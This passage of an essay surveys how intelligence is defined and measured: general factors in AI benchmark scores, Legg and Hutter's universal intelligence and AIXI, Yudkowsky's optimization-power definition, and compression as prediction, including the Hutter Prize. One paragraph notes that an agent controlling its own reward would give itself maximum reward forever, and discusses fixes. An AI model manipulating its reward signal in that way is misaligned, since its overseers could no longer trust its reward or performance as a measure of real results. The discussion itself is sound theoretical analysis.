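| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, smaller group | 11 | 7 | 78% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These shares are higher than the 40–60% typical of people. The studies are less independent than they look in the table, since two of them took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis. Zhu also counted a model more than once if it had been run at different reasoning settings, but there was still a dominant factor among the 89 models left after removing the repeats.

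Zeng and Papailiopoulos also hid some known scores and tried to predict them from the rest, which worked best with two factors. All 133 benchmarks contribute in the same direction to the larger factor, which ranks the models roughly by overall ability. The smaller factor has coding and long documents at one end and competition maths and web searching at the other. They then predicted the scores of 27 models, using for each model only data from before its release and five of its own scores. The median error was under five percentage points. This is close to what Alexander means by a bundle, because someone who knows a few of a model's abilities can make a good guess at the others.

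Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure something separate from academic tests, and found that the work benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. A simple average of the other 11 benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in a work benchmark that Zhu had held back. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but the improvement disappeared with some prediction methods. A single number therefore seems to capture most of what these benchmarks measure, but probably not quite all.

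### Why models might correlate when people don't

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which raises the correlations between scores on different tasks. Similarly, if a psychologist tested children aged five to fifteen together, vocabulary would correlate strongly with shoe size, simply because older children know more words and have bigger feet.

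Researchers can adjust for this by analysing only how far each model scores above or below what is typical for its release date. When Krakauer did so, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Zhu's equivalent figure, a share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common, fell from about 75% to 60%. With so few models, the true change could be anything from a five-point rise to a 33-point fall. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, which according to Zhu lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Release date and size therefore account for part of the general factor, but apparently not most of it. Adjusting for release date may remove too much, since later models really are better.

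Developers also train different models on overlapping collections of text from the internet, and redesign them every few months to raise their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. People share schools and textbooks too, but they don't go through repeated redesign aimed at improving their results on all the tests at once.

This hardly matters for predicting a model's score on another popular benchmark, but it matters more for tasks that developers have not been working on. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) argues that highly correlated benchmarks test only a few kinds of ability, however many benchmarks there are, and could leave others untested. A dozen written tests whose scores are correlated don't show how well a model would control a robot that folds laundry.

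Krakauer thinks the general factor may already be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to sell models specialised for reasoning. The later group has only four models, which Krakauer admits is too few for a firm conclusion. Zhu's much larger and more recent sample shows no such drop.

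Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation is that most correlations turn negative after he removes the general component, with an average of −0.24. Much of this is arithmetic. Once the part that five scores share is removed, a model that does better than its general level predicts on some tests must do worse on others, so the correlations will average about −0.25 even if the models have no real specialisation. But competition maths still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school maths with coding, which suggests some real specialisation in addition to the general factor.

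### Is intelligence a quantity?

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, so that it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. Epoch AI was encouraged to combine the benchmarks because models that score well on one tend to score well on others. In its own analysis, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

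Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and that the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose *a* is 1 for two benchmarks, and an old model scores 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The hard benchmark must be about two units more difficult. If a new model scores 88% on the hard benchmark, its capability is two units above that benchmark's difficulty and so four units above the old model's, even if the new model was never tested on the easy benchmark. The real calculation fits all the models and benchmarks together.

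The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius, and are set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Equal steps on the index need not be equal gains in capability, because the spacing comes from the choice of curve and not from the scores. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. Relabelling them 10, 100 and 1,000 and redrawing the curves to match would leave every predicted score the same, but progress would look explosive instead of steady. IQ has the same weakness. It gives a person's position relative to other people, so the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in ability as the step from 115 to 130.

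Ranking models is more reliable than measuring them, since relabelling doesn't change the order, but it is still imperfect. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second, much smaller component, named after Anthropic's Claude models because they tended to be good at carrying out tasks with software tools but worse at vision and maths. Two models with the same index value could therefore be good at noticeably different things. When the gap between two models is large, the correlations support saying that one is more capable than the other, but not that it is twice as intelligent.

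### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by success at achieving goals in different environments. But there are a vast number of goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much each should count. One reasonable formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one might give a very different score. Using human tasks as the standard doesn't solve this, because a standard based on dolphin abilities such as echolocation would be just as justified.

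Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman ability at some tasks, poor performance at others, and errors that few people would make. For example, a change imperceptible to humans may cause an image classifier to mislabel a photograph. Critics have concluded that such systems don't understand the categories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't perceive. People make perceptual errors too, and nobody takes optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

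They conclude that a ridiculous failure at an easy task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, nor does a high score on an IQ test show that it has it. Skill at IQ puzzles may go with wider abilities in people, but that correlation may not hold outside our species.

This last point seems the strongest part of their case. Suppose that people who remember more facts also tend to reason better, and that the same is true among AI models. A model might still remember more than a thousand people put together and reason no better than one of them. Somebody who used the human pattern to estimate the model's reasoning from its memory would then greatly overestimate it. The factor studies above compare models only with other models, so they can't rule this out.

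Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less persuasive about people. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, but the positive correlations Spearman noticed have turned up in many sets of tests and many populations. They also say that a single scale throws away a lot of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". However, current models' scores on the benchmarks researchers use are strongly correlated. They could fairly reply that those benchmarks cover a tiny part of what a mind might be asked to do.

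Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, explain why researchers can disagree about the same scores. Realists believe that intelligence is one universal capacity, which different systems have to different degrees. Pluralists believe that there are many capacities, each suited to its own surroundings, with no common measure. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same navigation problem differently, while a pluralist would say that the observer has read "the same problem" into the ant's behaviour.

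The two groups therefore interpret the same results differently. Larger models trained on more data improve smoothly at many tasks. Realists take this as a sign that the models are approaching a general method of problem-solving, while pluralists think the models are picking up more of the statistical patterns in text. When a model fails at planning, realists tend to expect more training or a better design to fix the problem, while pluralists tend to attribute it to a basic mismatch with human thought. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft described GPT-4 as an early form of AGI because it did well in areas as different as maths, medicine and law. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had warned against this sort of inference in 2021, quoting a remark that the first monkey to climb a tree was not making progress towards the moon.

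Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism has a drawback. If each creature can only be judged in its own surroundings, every surviving species counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They also recognise positions between realism and pluralism, and Alexander seems to hold one. His argument depends on abilities going together, which is a weaker claim than that a single process produces them. More benchmark scores could show that he is wrong, even if they never settle the dispute between realists and pluralists.

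### What would break the bundle

Among AI models, abilities would no longer go together if scores in one domain stopped predicting scores in another after researchers adjusted for release date and size. In the four-test example, every 0.4 would become 0 and the general component would disappear. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method would then predict a model's unseen scores in other domains no better than a guess based on each benchmark's average. Negative correlations would weaken the case further, because models good at coding, say, would tend to be worse than others at writing. One pair of benchmarks in Krakauer's data, for coding and for difficult general knowledge, has a correlation of only 0.04, but that figure may be based on as few as five models.

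Comparisons between people and machines could fail even if the correlations among models stayed high. A machine might beat nearly everyone at half of all tasks and lose to nearly everyone at the other half, with nobody able to predict which half a new task would fall into. Asking whether that machine was more intelligent than a person would be like asking whether Tyson is stronger than Schwarzenegger. If the machine instead beat nearly everyone at nearly every task, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about how to weight the tasks would matter much less in practice, because almost any reasonable weighting would put the machine ahead.

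## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes other things that help people achieve their goals, such as physical strength or wealth. McCarthy thought that intelligence comes in kinds and degrees, and that whether a machine is intelligent is therefore not a yes-or-no question. He also admitted that there was no solid definition yet that didn't refer to human intelligence, because researchers couldn't say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

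Chess was one of McCarthy's examples. To beat a world champion by brute force, a program has to examine about 200 million positions a second. McCarthy thought that such programs substitute computation for understanding, and that their designers don't know how people play so well with so much less computation. So although his definition mentions only achieving goals, he also cared how a system achieved them.

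Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), asked in a 2016 essay what makes something a goal. According to *Rich Sutton*, Andy Matuschak's notes on the essay, Sutton borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way is useful to an observer. Most people can predict a chess program's next move better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its code. A thermostat is so simple that an observer gains little by thinking of it as trying to keep a room at 20 degrees. Sutton returned to the subject in 2020 in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*.

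If goals depend on the observer, so does success. Suppose a grandmaster loses to her young daughter. Someone who thinks she was trying to win will say she played badly, but someone who thinks she was trying to encourage the child may say she played skilfully.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid this problem by giving every agent the same goal, which is to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number for how good its situation is, and the agent sends back an action. Animal trainers do much the same when they use treats to teach a dog a trick they can't explain to it. Different environments reward different things, so the agent has to learn which actions lead to reward.

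In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses whether zero, one or two of them will land heads. If it is right, it keeps the coins. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, "two heads" is right 64% of the time, and a good agent will notice this and switch to that guess.

The formula for an agent's universal intelligence adds up its results over all environments:

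Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from the history of observations, rewards and actions so far. It could be a program or a person at a keyboard.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
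- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1 in 1,024.

Legg and Hutter limit the total reward because it is not obvious how patient an agent should be. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a step, while another earns 0.2 a step during 80 steps of exploring and 1.0 a step afterwards. After 100 steps the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose the number of steps after which to compare agents. If an environment's rewards can't add up to more than 1, they have to shrink eventually, and how fast they shrink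 depends on the environment. The sum therefore includes some environments that favour quick results and others that favour patience.

Simple environments are given more weight for two reasons. The first is that there are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same weight would make the total infinite. The second is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same first four terms, followed by 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. If simple environments count for more, an agent that follows Occam's razor by expecting simple patterns will do best on average.

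Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence doesn't reward luck, because it scores an agent across many environments. They imagine a game in which a man points to one banknote after another and hands over each one if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The same game without the gun has a shorter description, so it gets more weight, and the sensible player scores higher across the two games.

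Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because an agent has to guess which environment it is in, and Occam's razor applies to that guess. A complex environment isn't necessarily a difficult one, since even an extremely complicated environment could give full reward whatever the agent does.

To check that the formula ranks agents sensibly, Legg and Hutter compare some simple ones. An agent that acts at random does badly in most environments. A basic learner keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and usually takes that action. It beats the random agent in almost every environment, but it fails in one that rewards only doing something different from last time, because it doesn't remember its own last action. An agent that remembers two steps can succeed there.

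Even this agent does badly on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward at every step. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down on the next step gives more than five times the reward of two rests. An agent that looks two steps ahead will climb. Each improvement raises the agent's universal intelligence, as one would hope.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, ranks below the basic learner. It earns a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter think this ranking is right for a measure of general intelligence. They are less sure how people would rank, because human brains are specialised for information from the human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score higher than some existing learning algorithms. If a person would not, the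 definition would do badly on Carnap's first criterion, similarity to ordinary use.

AIXI, an agent Hutter had described earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed, weights each one by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, though no computer could run it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car, because it starts out knowing nothing about Earth. A system designed for driving would drive much better than AIXI but do worse in almost every other environment.

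### How the choice of language changes the ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. A toy case with only three environments shows how much the choice of language can matter. A specialist earns the full reward in environment A and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

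| Environment | Complexity and weight in language 1 | Complexity and weight in language 2 | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits, 1/4 | 5 bits, 1/32 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits, 1/8 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits, 1/32 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |

In the first language, the specialist scores 0.25 and the generalist scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.244, so the specialist is slightly more intelligent. In the second language, the same specialist scores only 1/32, or about 0.031, while the same generalist still scores about 0.244 because it does equally well in every environment.

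Changing the language shifts every complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. This makes little difference when the object is a string of a million bits. But in universal intelligence each complexity is an exponent, so a shift of three bits can change a weight by a factor of eight, as it did for the specialist. The environments with the shortest programs also have most of the total weight, so a shift of a few bits matters most there.

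Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly the choice of programming language can skew a universal prior, which is a set of weights that gives every computable environment some chance of being the real one. For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, they describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, its reward is zero forever. In a suitably contrived language, this environment has a very short program, so it gets about half of the total weight.

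Suppose AIXI uses that language and assigns the punishing environment 100 times the probability of all the normal ones together. Suppose also that it expects a total reward of 0.05 if it always presses left. If it presses right, it has about a 99% chance of getting nothing from then on. Even if the other 1% led to the maximum reward of 1, pressing right would be worth less than 0.01. So AIXI keeps pressing left. It never learns that pressing right would go unpunished, because the two kinds of environment look identical as long as it presses left.

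Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They conclude that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under a different universal prior, while any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They call universal intelligence "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped to invent the measure.

They also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a limited lifetime, using a language in which every program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, one bit for each step of its life. The agent's average reward over all possible strings doesn't depend on its actions, so every policy is equally good. They admit that the language is unnatural, since even its shortest program has more bits than the agent's life has steps.

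Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Someone who inspected a language with a built-in punishing environment would probably reject it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *AIXI can be arbitrarily bad* similarly replied that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced to. But then somebody has to decide which priors are good, and Leike and Hutter report that attempts to identify a natural reference machine have not succeeded.

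Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does better than another in every computable environment. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards what the apparently worse one does. Which agent ranks higher therefore depends on the weights. Sensible languages might still rank Deep Blue and the basic learner the same way, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) nevertheless uses universal intelligence to describe AGI and superintelligence as regions of one continuum, with AIXI at the far end. This seems reasonable as a rough picture, which needs no exact thresholds. A claim that a particular system had reached a particular point would be harder to defend, because the scale depends on the choice of language.

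*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the connection between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. Preferring the simplest explanation may be a good rule for an agent that has to guess, but it doesn't follow that success in a two-bit environment is eight times as important as success in a five-bit one. Adding up the results, whatever the weights, also assumes that success in different environments is comparable. Oldenburg and colleagues identify this as a realist assumption, so pluralists about intelligence would presumably reject it.

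### Can anyone measure it?

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity. They can't check for every possible regularity, so in practice they check for many. If they defined randomness as passing those particular checks, someone could design a patterned sequence that passed them all.

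This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a definition has to be measurable, but people who want to compare real systems still need a test. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs, treating each one as an environment, and averaging the agent's results with appropriate weights. Legg and Joel Veness later did roughly this in their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient test. Such a test must generate programs in a particular language, so its results can depend on the choice of language too.

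In José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, an older related test, test-takers give the next letter in a sequence. The answer to "a, d, g, j" is "m", and this question has a complexity of 9 on the test's scale. "A, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12. It interleaves two sequences, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards two letters at a time, so the answer is "g". The test's measure of complexity includes a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it possible to compute. The test includes only questions with one answer that is clearly simpler than the alternatives, so it is less sensitive to the choice of programming language.

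Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-test is that the test taker only predicts and never acts. The idea behind the test is still in use, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a C-test that uses a large language model as its reference.

Another repair is to limit the measure to some environments. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score between 0 and 1. This makes the result computable, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, which Legg and Hutter were trying to avoid.

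AIXI is even harder to compute than the complexity of a string. A computer can produce a series of estimates of a string's complexity that eventually settles on the right value, although nobody will know when it has. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no computer can do the same for AIXI, but that one can for a version whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best possible, however small.

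### Resources and rewards

Universal intelligence does not depend on how much computation an agent uses. In principle, an enormous look-up table with a stored response to every situation could score as highly as an ingenious program. Legg and Hutter accept this, because they care only whether the agent succeeds. They also think people rarely judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller.

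They do reward data efficiency, since an agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns. But they regard a limit on computation as either superfluous, because every real machine has one, or wrong, because a machine with unlimited computing power could still be intelligent. Wang disagrees. Chen quotes his definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". By that definition, AIXI is not the perfect example of intelligence, because it has unlimited computing power. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* takes a middle position by scoring performance separately and then relating the score to energy use. It also attributes intelligence to the algorithm and hardware together, since the same program can do better on a faster machine.

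Another problem with assuming that every goal comes as a reward is that an agent might control its own reward. In people, reward is partly internal, like the pain of touching something hot. Legg and Hutter admit that if an agent had complete control over its reward, its best policy would be to give itself the maximum forever, and their measure would be meaningless. They suggest adding a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and gives the agent its reward. A commenter on *Save the princess a tale of AIXI and utility* proposes dropping reward and scoring whole histories of the world by how desirable they are. An agent would then gain nothing by fooling its own sensors unless the world had improved.

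Some researchers don't see the assumption as a problem. In a conversation that AIhub published, another participant suggested to Sutton that an agent trying to maximise reward in a general setting would become generally intelligent. Sutton answered that this was "not unfair".

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes intelligence as generating new examples of a concept from given ones, well enough to satisfy a judge who compares them. For example, someone who has seen a few chairs might draw another that the judge accepts as a chair. A form of Legg and Hutter's definition is the special case in which the examples are the best possible ways of behaving in an environment and the judge is that environment's reward. The broader definition still requires someone to choose the judge.

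### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky proposed in October 2008 that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering the future towards outcomes the agent prefers. Yudkowsky measures it by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit.

For example, ten light switches have 1,024 possible settings. Someone who wants them all on, and succeeds, has reached the best of the 1,024 settings, which is 10 bits of optimization. Eleven settings have at least nine switches on, so someone who leaves one off has achieved log₂(1,024 ÷ 11), or about 6.5 bits.

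These figures depend on how one counts the outcomes. If only the number of switches turned on matters, there are 11 possible outcomes, from none to ten, and turning them all on is worth only about 3.5 bits. Yudkowsky acknowledged difficulties in measuring the improbability of an outcome. As with the choice of reference machine, a number that looks objective depends on an earlier decision about how to describe the world.

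Each word in the definition excludes something. "Optimization" excludes an asteroid heading for Earth, which could do enormous damage but won't return to its course if people deflect it. A tiger, by contrast, will follow someone who runs and wait below if they climb a tree.

Yudkowsky's term "cross-domain" excludes the tiger, which can't cope with poisoned meat or a tank, and Deep Blue, which only plays chess. It also excludes bees and beavers, because bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can build what the other does. A person can watch both animals and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky accepted that no mind can do well in all possible universes, and thought that people are adapted to fairly simple processes in orderly ones. This is close to Legg and Hutter's reason for giving simple environments more weight, though Yudkowsky gave no formula for it.

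"Efficient" excludes systems that succeed only by using huge resources. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises the idea as dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it needs, or by the amount of optimization that went into making it. A giant look-up table would score badly because someone would have had to work out all the answers beforehand.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense. A simple calculation supports him. Someone who tries 1,024 options at random and keeps the best will typically achieve about 10 bits of optimization, and someone who tries 2,048 will achieve about 11. Both use the same method, but dividing bits by the number of tries would make the first searcher look almost twice as intelligent.

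Hanson suggested a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on several inputs. It can show how much output rises when one input increases. He thought the hard part would be grouping different tasks and inputs, and deciding which inputs count as intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has a natural unit of output for a hypothesis or the design of a drug. He also thought that intelligent agents often succeed by finding a method that wasn't in anyone's diagram of inputs and outputs. Hanson answered that dividing by "resources" would require the same grouping of inputs.

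Other commenters doubted that efficiency belongs in the definition. One compared a supercomputer that thinks like an eight-year-old with a phone that thinks like a seven-year-old and uses a thousandth of the resources. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, which is the same intuition as in Legg and Hutter's rat example. Another argued that if resource use matters, it should be part of the goal, so that a wasteful solution already counts as a worse outcome.

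What counts as a resource is also unclear. Energy is an obvious candidate, but the energy in an atom's nucleus is useless to an agent that can't release it. If a resource is anything an intelligent agent can use, the definition becomes circular. A comment on *Economic definition of intelligence*, a follow-up to Yudkowsky's proposal, defines a resource as something the agent could have spent on another goal. Under that definition, it makes no sense to ask how efficiently an agent pursues all its ultimate goals taken together, because there is nothing else it would want to spend its resources on.

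Some commenters questioned the emphasis on action. One asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent if nobody moved the pieces for it. Another replied that without any output, nobody could tell Deep Blue from a heavy metal box. A harder case is a machine that works out what its user wants and gives excellent advice. It seems intelligent, although it has no preferences of its own and leaves someone else to act. Sutton's account of goals could cover this case, because an observer might find it useful to say that the machine's goal is to help its user.

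### Is evolution intelligent?

Natural selection fits the first two parts of Yudkowsky's definition quite well. It has produced both bees and beavers, and it can use any chain of cause and effect that changes how many offspring an organism leaves. Yudkowsky still thought it was extremely stupid by human standards, because it has to run millions of real experiments, while a biologist can rule out whole classes of designs by thinking about them. He called it the limiting case of design with no intelligence at all.

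That last step doesn't follow from his own measure. A large amount of optimization divided by a huge amount of resources is small but not zero, so by his definition evolution should have a little intelligence.

One commenter thought Yudkowsky had underestimated evolution. Sexual reproduction, for example, combines useful genes from two parents, and some organisms mutate faster when under stress. So evolution has improved its own method of searching, and the commenter was willing to call it a very alien form of intelligence. Others pointed out that animals do some of the selecting when they choose mates, and that cultural change is much faster than genetic change.

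Yudkowsky argued that evolution need not be intelligent to produce people, since a designer can lack the abilities of what it designs. His example was Deep Blue, whose programmers couldn't play chess as well as it did.

It is unclear how intelligent evolution is by Legg and Hutter's measure, because someone would first have to decide what its observations, actions and rewards are. The measure also ignores how many organisms evolution uses up, and that number is Yudkowsky's main reason for calling evolution stupid. If evolution did qualify as an agent, it could therefore score well on the measure despite being stupid by Yudkowsky's standard.

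## Intelligence as prediction and compression

Legg and Hutter criticised the C-test for measuring only prediction. Other researchers think intelligence consists mostly of prediction. In their view, understanding something means knowing what to expect from it, so a system that predicts data better has understood more of it.

Suppose a document contains the words "348 plus 467 is", followed by three digits. A reader who can add will expect 815, while one who can't has to treat all 1,000 possible endings as equally likely. Matt Mahoney, who runs a benchmark for text compression programs, gives the example of "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach", which sound almost the same. Only someone who knows what people tend to say can tell which is more probable.

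### Why better predictions make a smaller file

Lossless compression turns a file into a smaller one from which a computer can recover the original exactly. In 1948 Claude Shannon worked out how small the file can be, on average, if the compressor knows how likely each symbol is. The best strategy is to spend few bits on likely symbols and many on unlikely ones. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, calls the ideal number of bits for a symbol its surprisal. If a model gives the next symbol probability *p*, its surprisal is −log₂ *p*. A probability of 1/2 therefore costs one bit, 1/8 costs three, and certainty costs nothing. The ideal size of the whole file is the sum

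L = Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the symbol at position *t*, and *p* is the probability that the model gave it after seeing all the earlier symbols.

Two predictors can need different numbers of bits to encode the same sequence, such as ABABABAB. The first treats A and B as equally likely every time, so it needs eight bits. The second also starts with even odds, but then gives a probability of 7/8 to a change of letter and 1/8 to a repeat. It needs one bit for the first letter and about 0.19 bits for each of the other seven, or about 2.35 bits in total. However, it needs three bits for each repeat, so it would need 22 bits for AAAAAAAA, while the first predictor would still need eight.

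A file can't contain 0.19 of a bit, so the saving depends on encoding the whole sequence at once. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how arithmetic coding does this. The encoder starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and splits it in proportion to the probabilities of the possible letters. With the second predictor, the first A narrows the range to the lower half, from 0 to 0.5. The next letter, B, has 7/8 of that half, so the range becomes 0.0625 to 0.5. Likely letters shrink the range only slightly, and after all eight letters the range runs from about 0.175 to 0.371.

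Every number that begins 0.0011 in binary lies inside that range, so the encoder can store the sequence as 0011. This takes four bits rather than 2.35, but with exact arithmetic the rounding adds less than two bits in total, however long the file is. To recover the letters, a decoder runs the same predictor, splits the range the same way, and checks at each step which part contains the number.

Developers train a language model by adjusting it to reduce its average surprisal on a huge amount of text. Both Greene and Delétang et al. point out that this is the same as training it to compress that text, even if nobody uses it to make a smaller file.

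A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If its output grows by two bits when the next letter is "e" and by seven bits when it is "z", it has in effect given "e" a probability of 1/4 and "z" a probability of 1/128. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, a common compression program, this way to generate the right halves of photographs from the left halves. Neither gzip nor a language model produced coherent pictures, but gzip's were much noisier.

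*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) points out the same imbalance in other work, where language models make good compressors but predictors built from ordinary compressors are comparatively poor. This imbalance is consistent with the equivalence, because gzip compresses text much less well than language models do. Gzip also saves space by matching whole repeated strings, and most of that saving disappears when it is used to predict one letter at a time.

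### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that doesn't require anyone to choose a model. It takes a weighted average of the forecasts from every predictor that can be written as a program in a given programming language. A predictor with a program of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2^(−*n*), so simpler predictors count for more, as simpler environments do in universal intelligence. After each symbol, Solomonoff's predictor multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave the symbol.

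Suppose the even-odds predictor above has a three-bit program and the alternating predictor has a six-bit one. The even-odds predictor then starts with eight times as much weight. After ABABABAB, the alternating predictor has about six times as much weight as the even-odds one, because it assigned that sequence a probability about 50 times as high.

Delétang and colleagues give a short proof that this ideal predictor's total surprisal exceeds that of any predictor it contains by at most the length of that predictor's program. If the best predictor of the books in some library has a program of a million bits, the total surprisal of Solomonoff's predictor over the whole library is at most a million bits higher, however many books there are. No computer can implement Solomonoff's predictor, since it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, but it serves as a standard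 for judging real predictors.

The choice of programming language matters less for prediction than for AIXI. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total surprisal. AIXI could be stuck with a bad prior forever because it never tried the action that would have corrected it, but a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so enough data will correct its prior. With only a little data, the prior may still determine the prediction.

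### The Hutter Prize

Hutter turned this view of intelligence into an operational test by sponsoring a prize, since 2006, for compressing a fixed extract from Wikipedia. He reasons, in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, that a compressor has to find regularities in data, and that Wikipedia covers so much human knowledge that its ultimate compressor would have to understand that knowledge. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* goes further and states that compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures".

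The original file had 100 million bytes. Since 2020 entrants have had to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia from March 2006. They have to reproduce the file exactly. Their score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it, so nobody can win by storing the text in the program. The program may not use outside information, and it has to finish in less than about 50 hours with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. Fraser (2026, *The Hutter Prize*) notes that it also can't use GPUs, the chips that usually run large neural networks.

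The Hutter Prize has a nominal fund of 500,000 euros. Anyone who beats the record by at least 1% receives the same percentage of the fund. The public has at least 30 days to comment before the organisers pay.

As of April 2026, the prize's page listed Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll as the record holders. In September 2024 they reduced the file to 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of its original size, and won 7,950 euros. Their result was only about 5% smaller than the best one from 2019, before the prize moved to the larger file.

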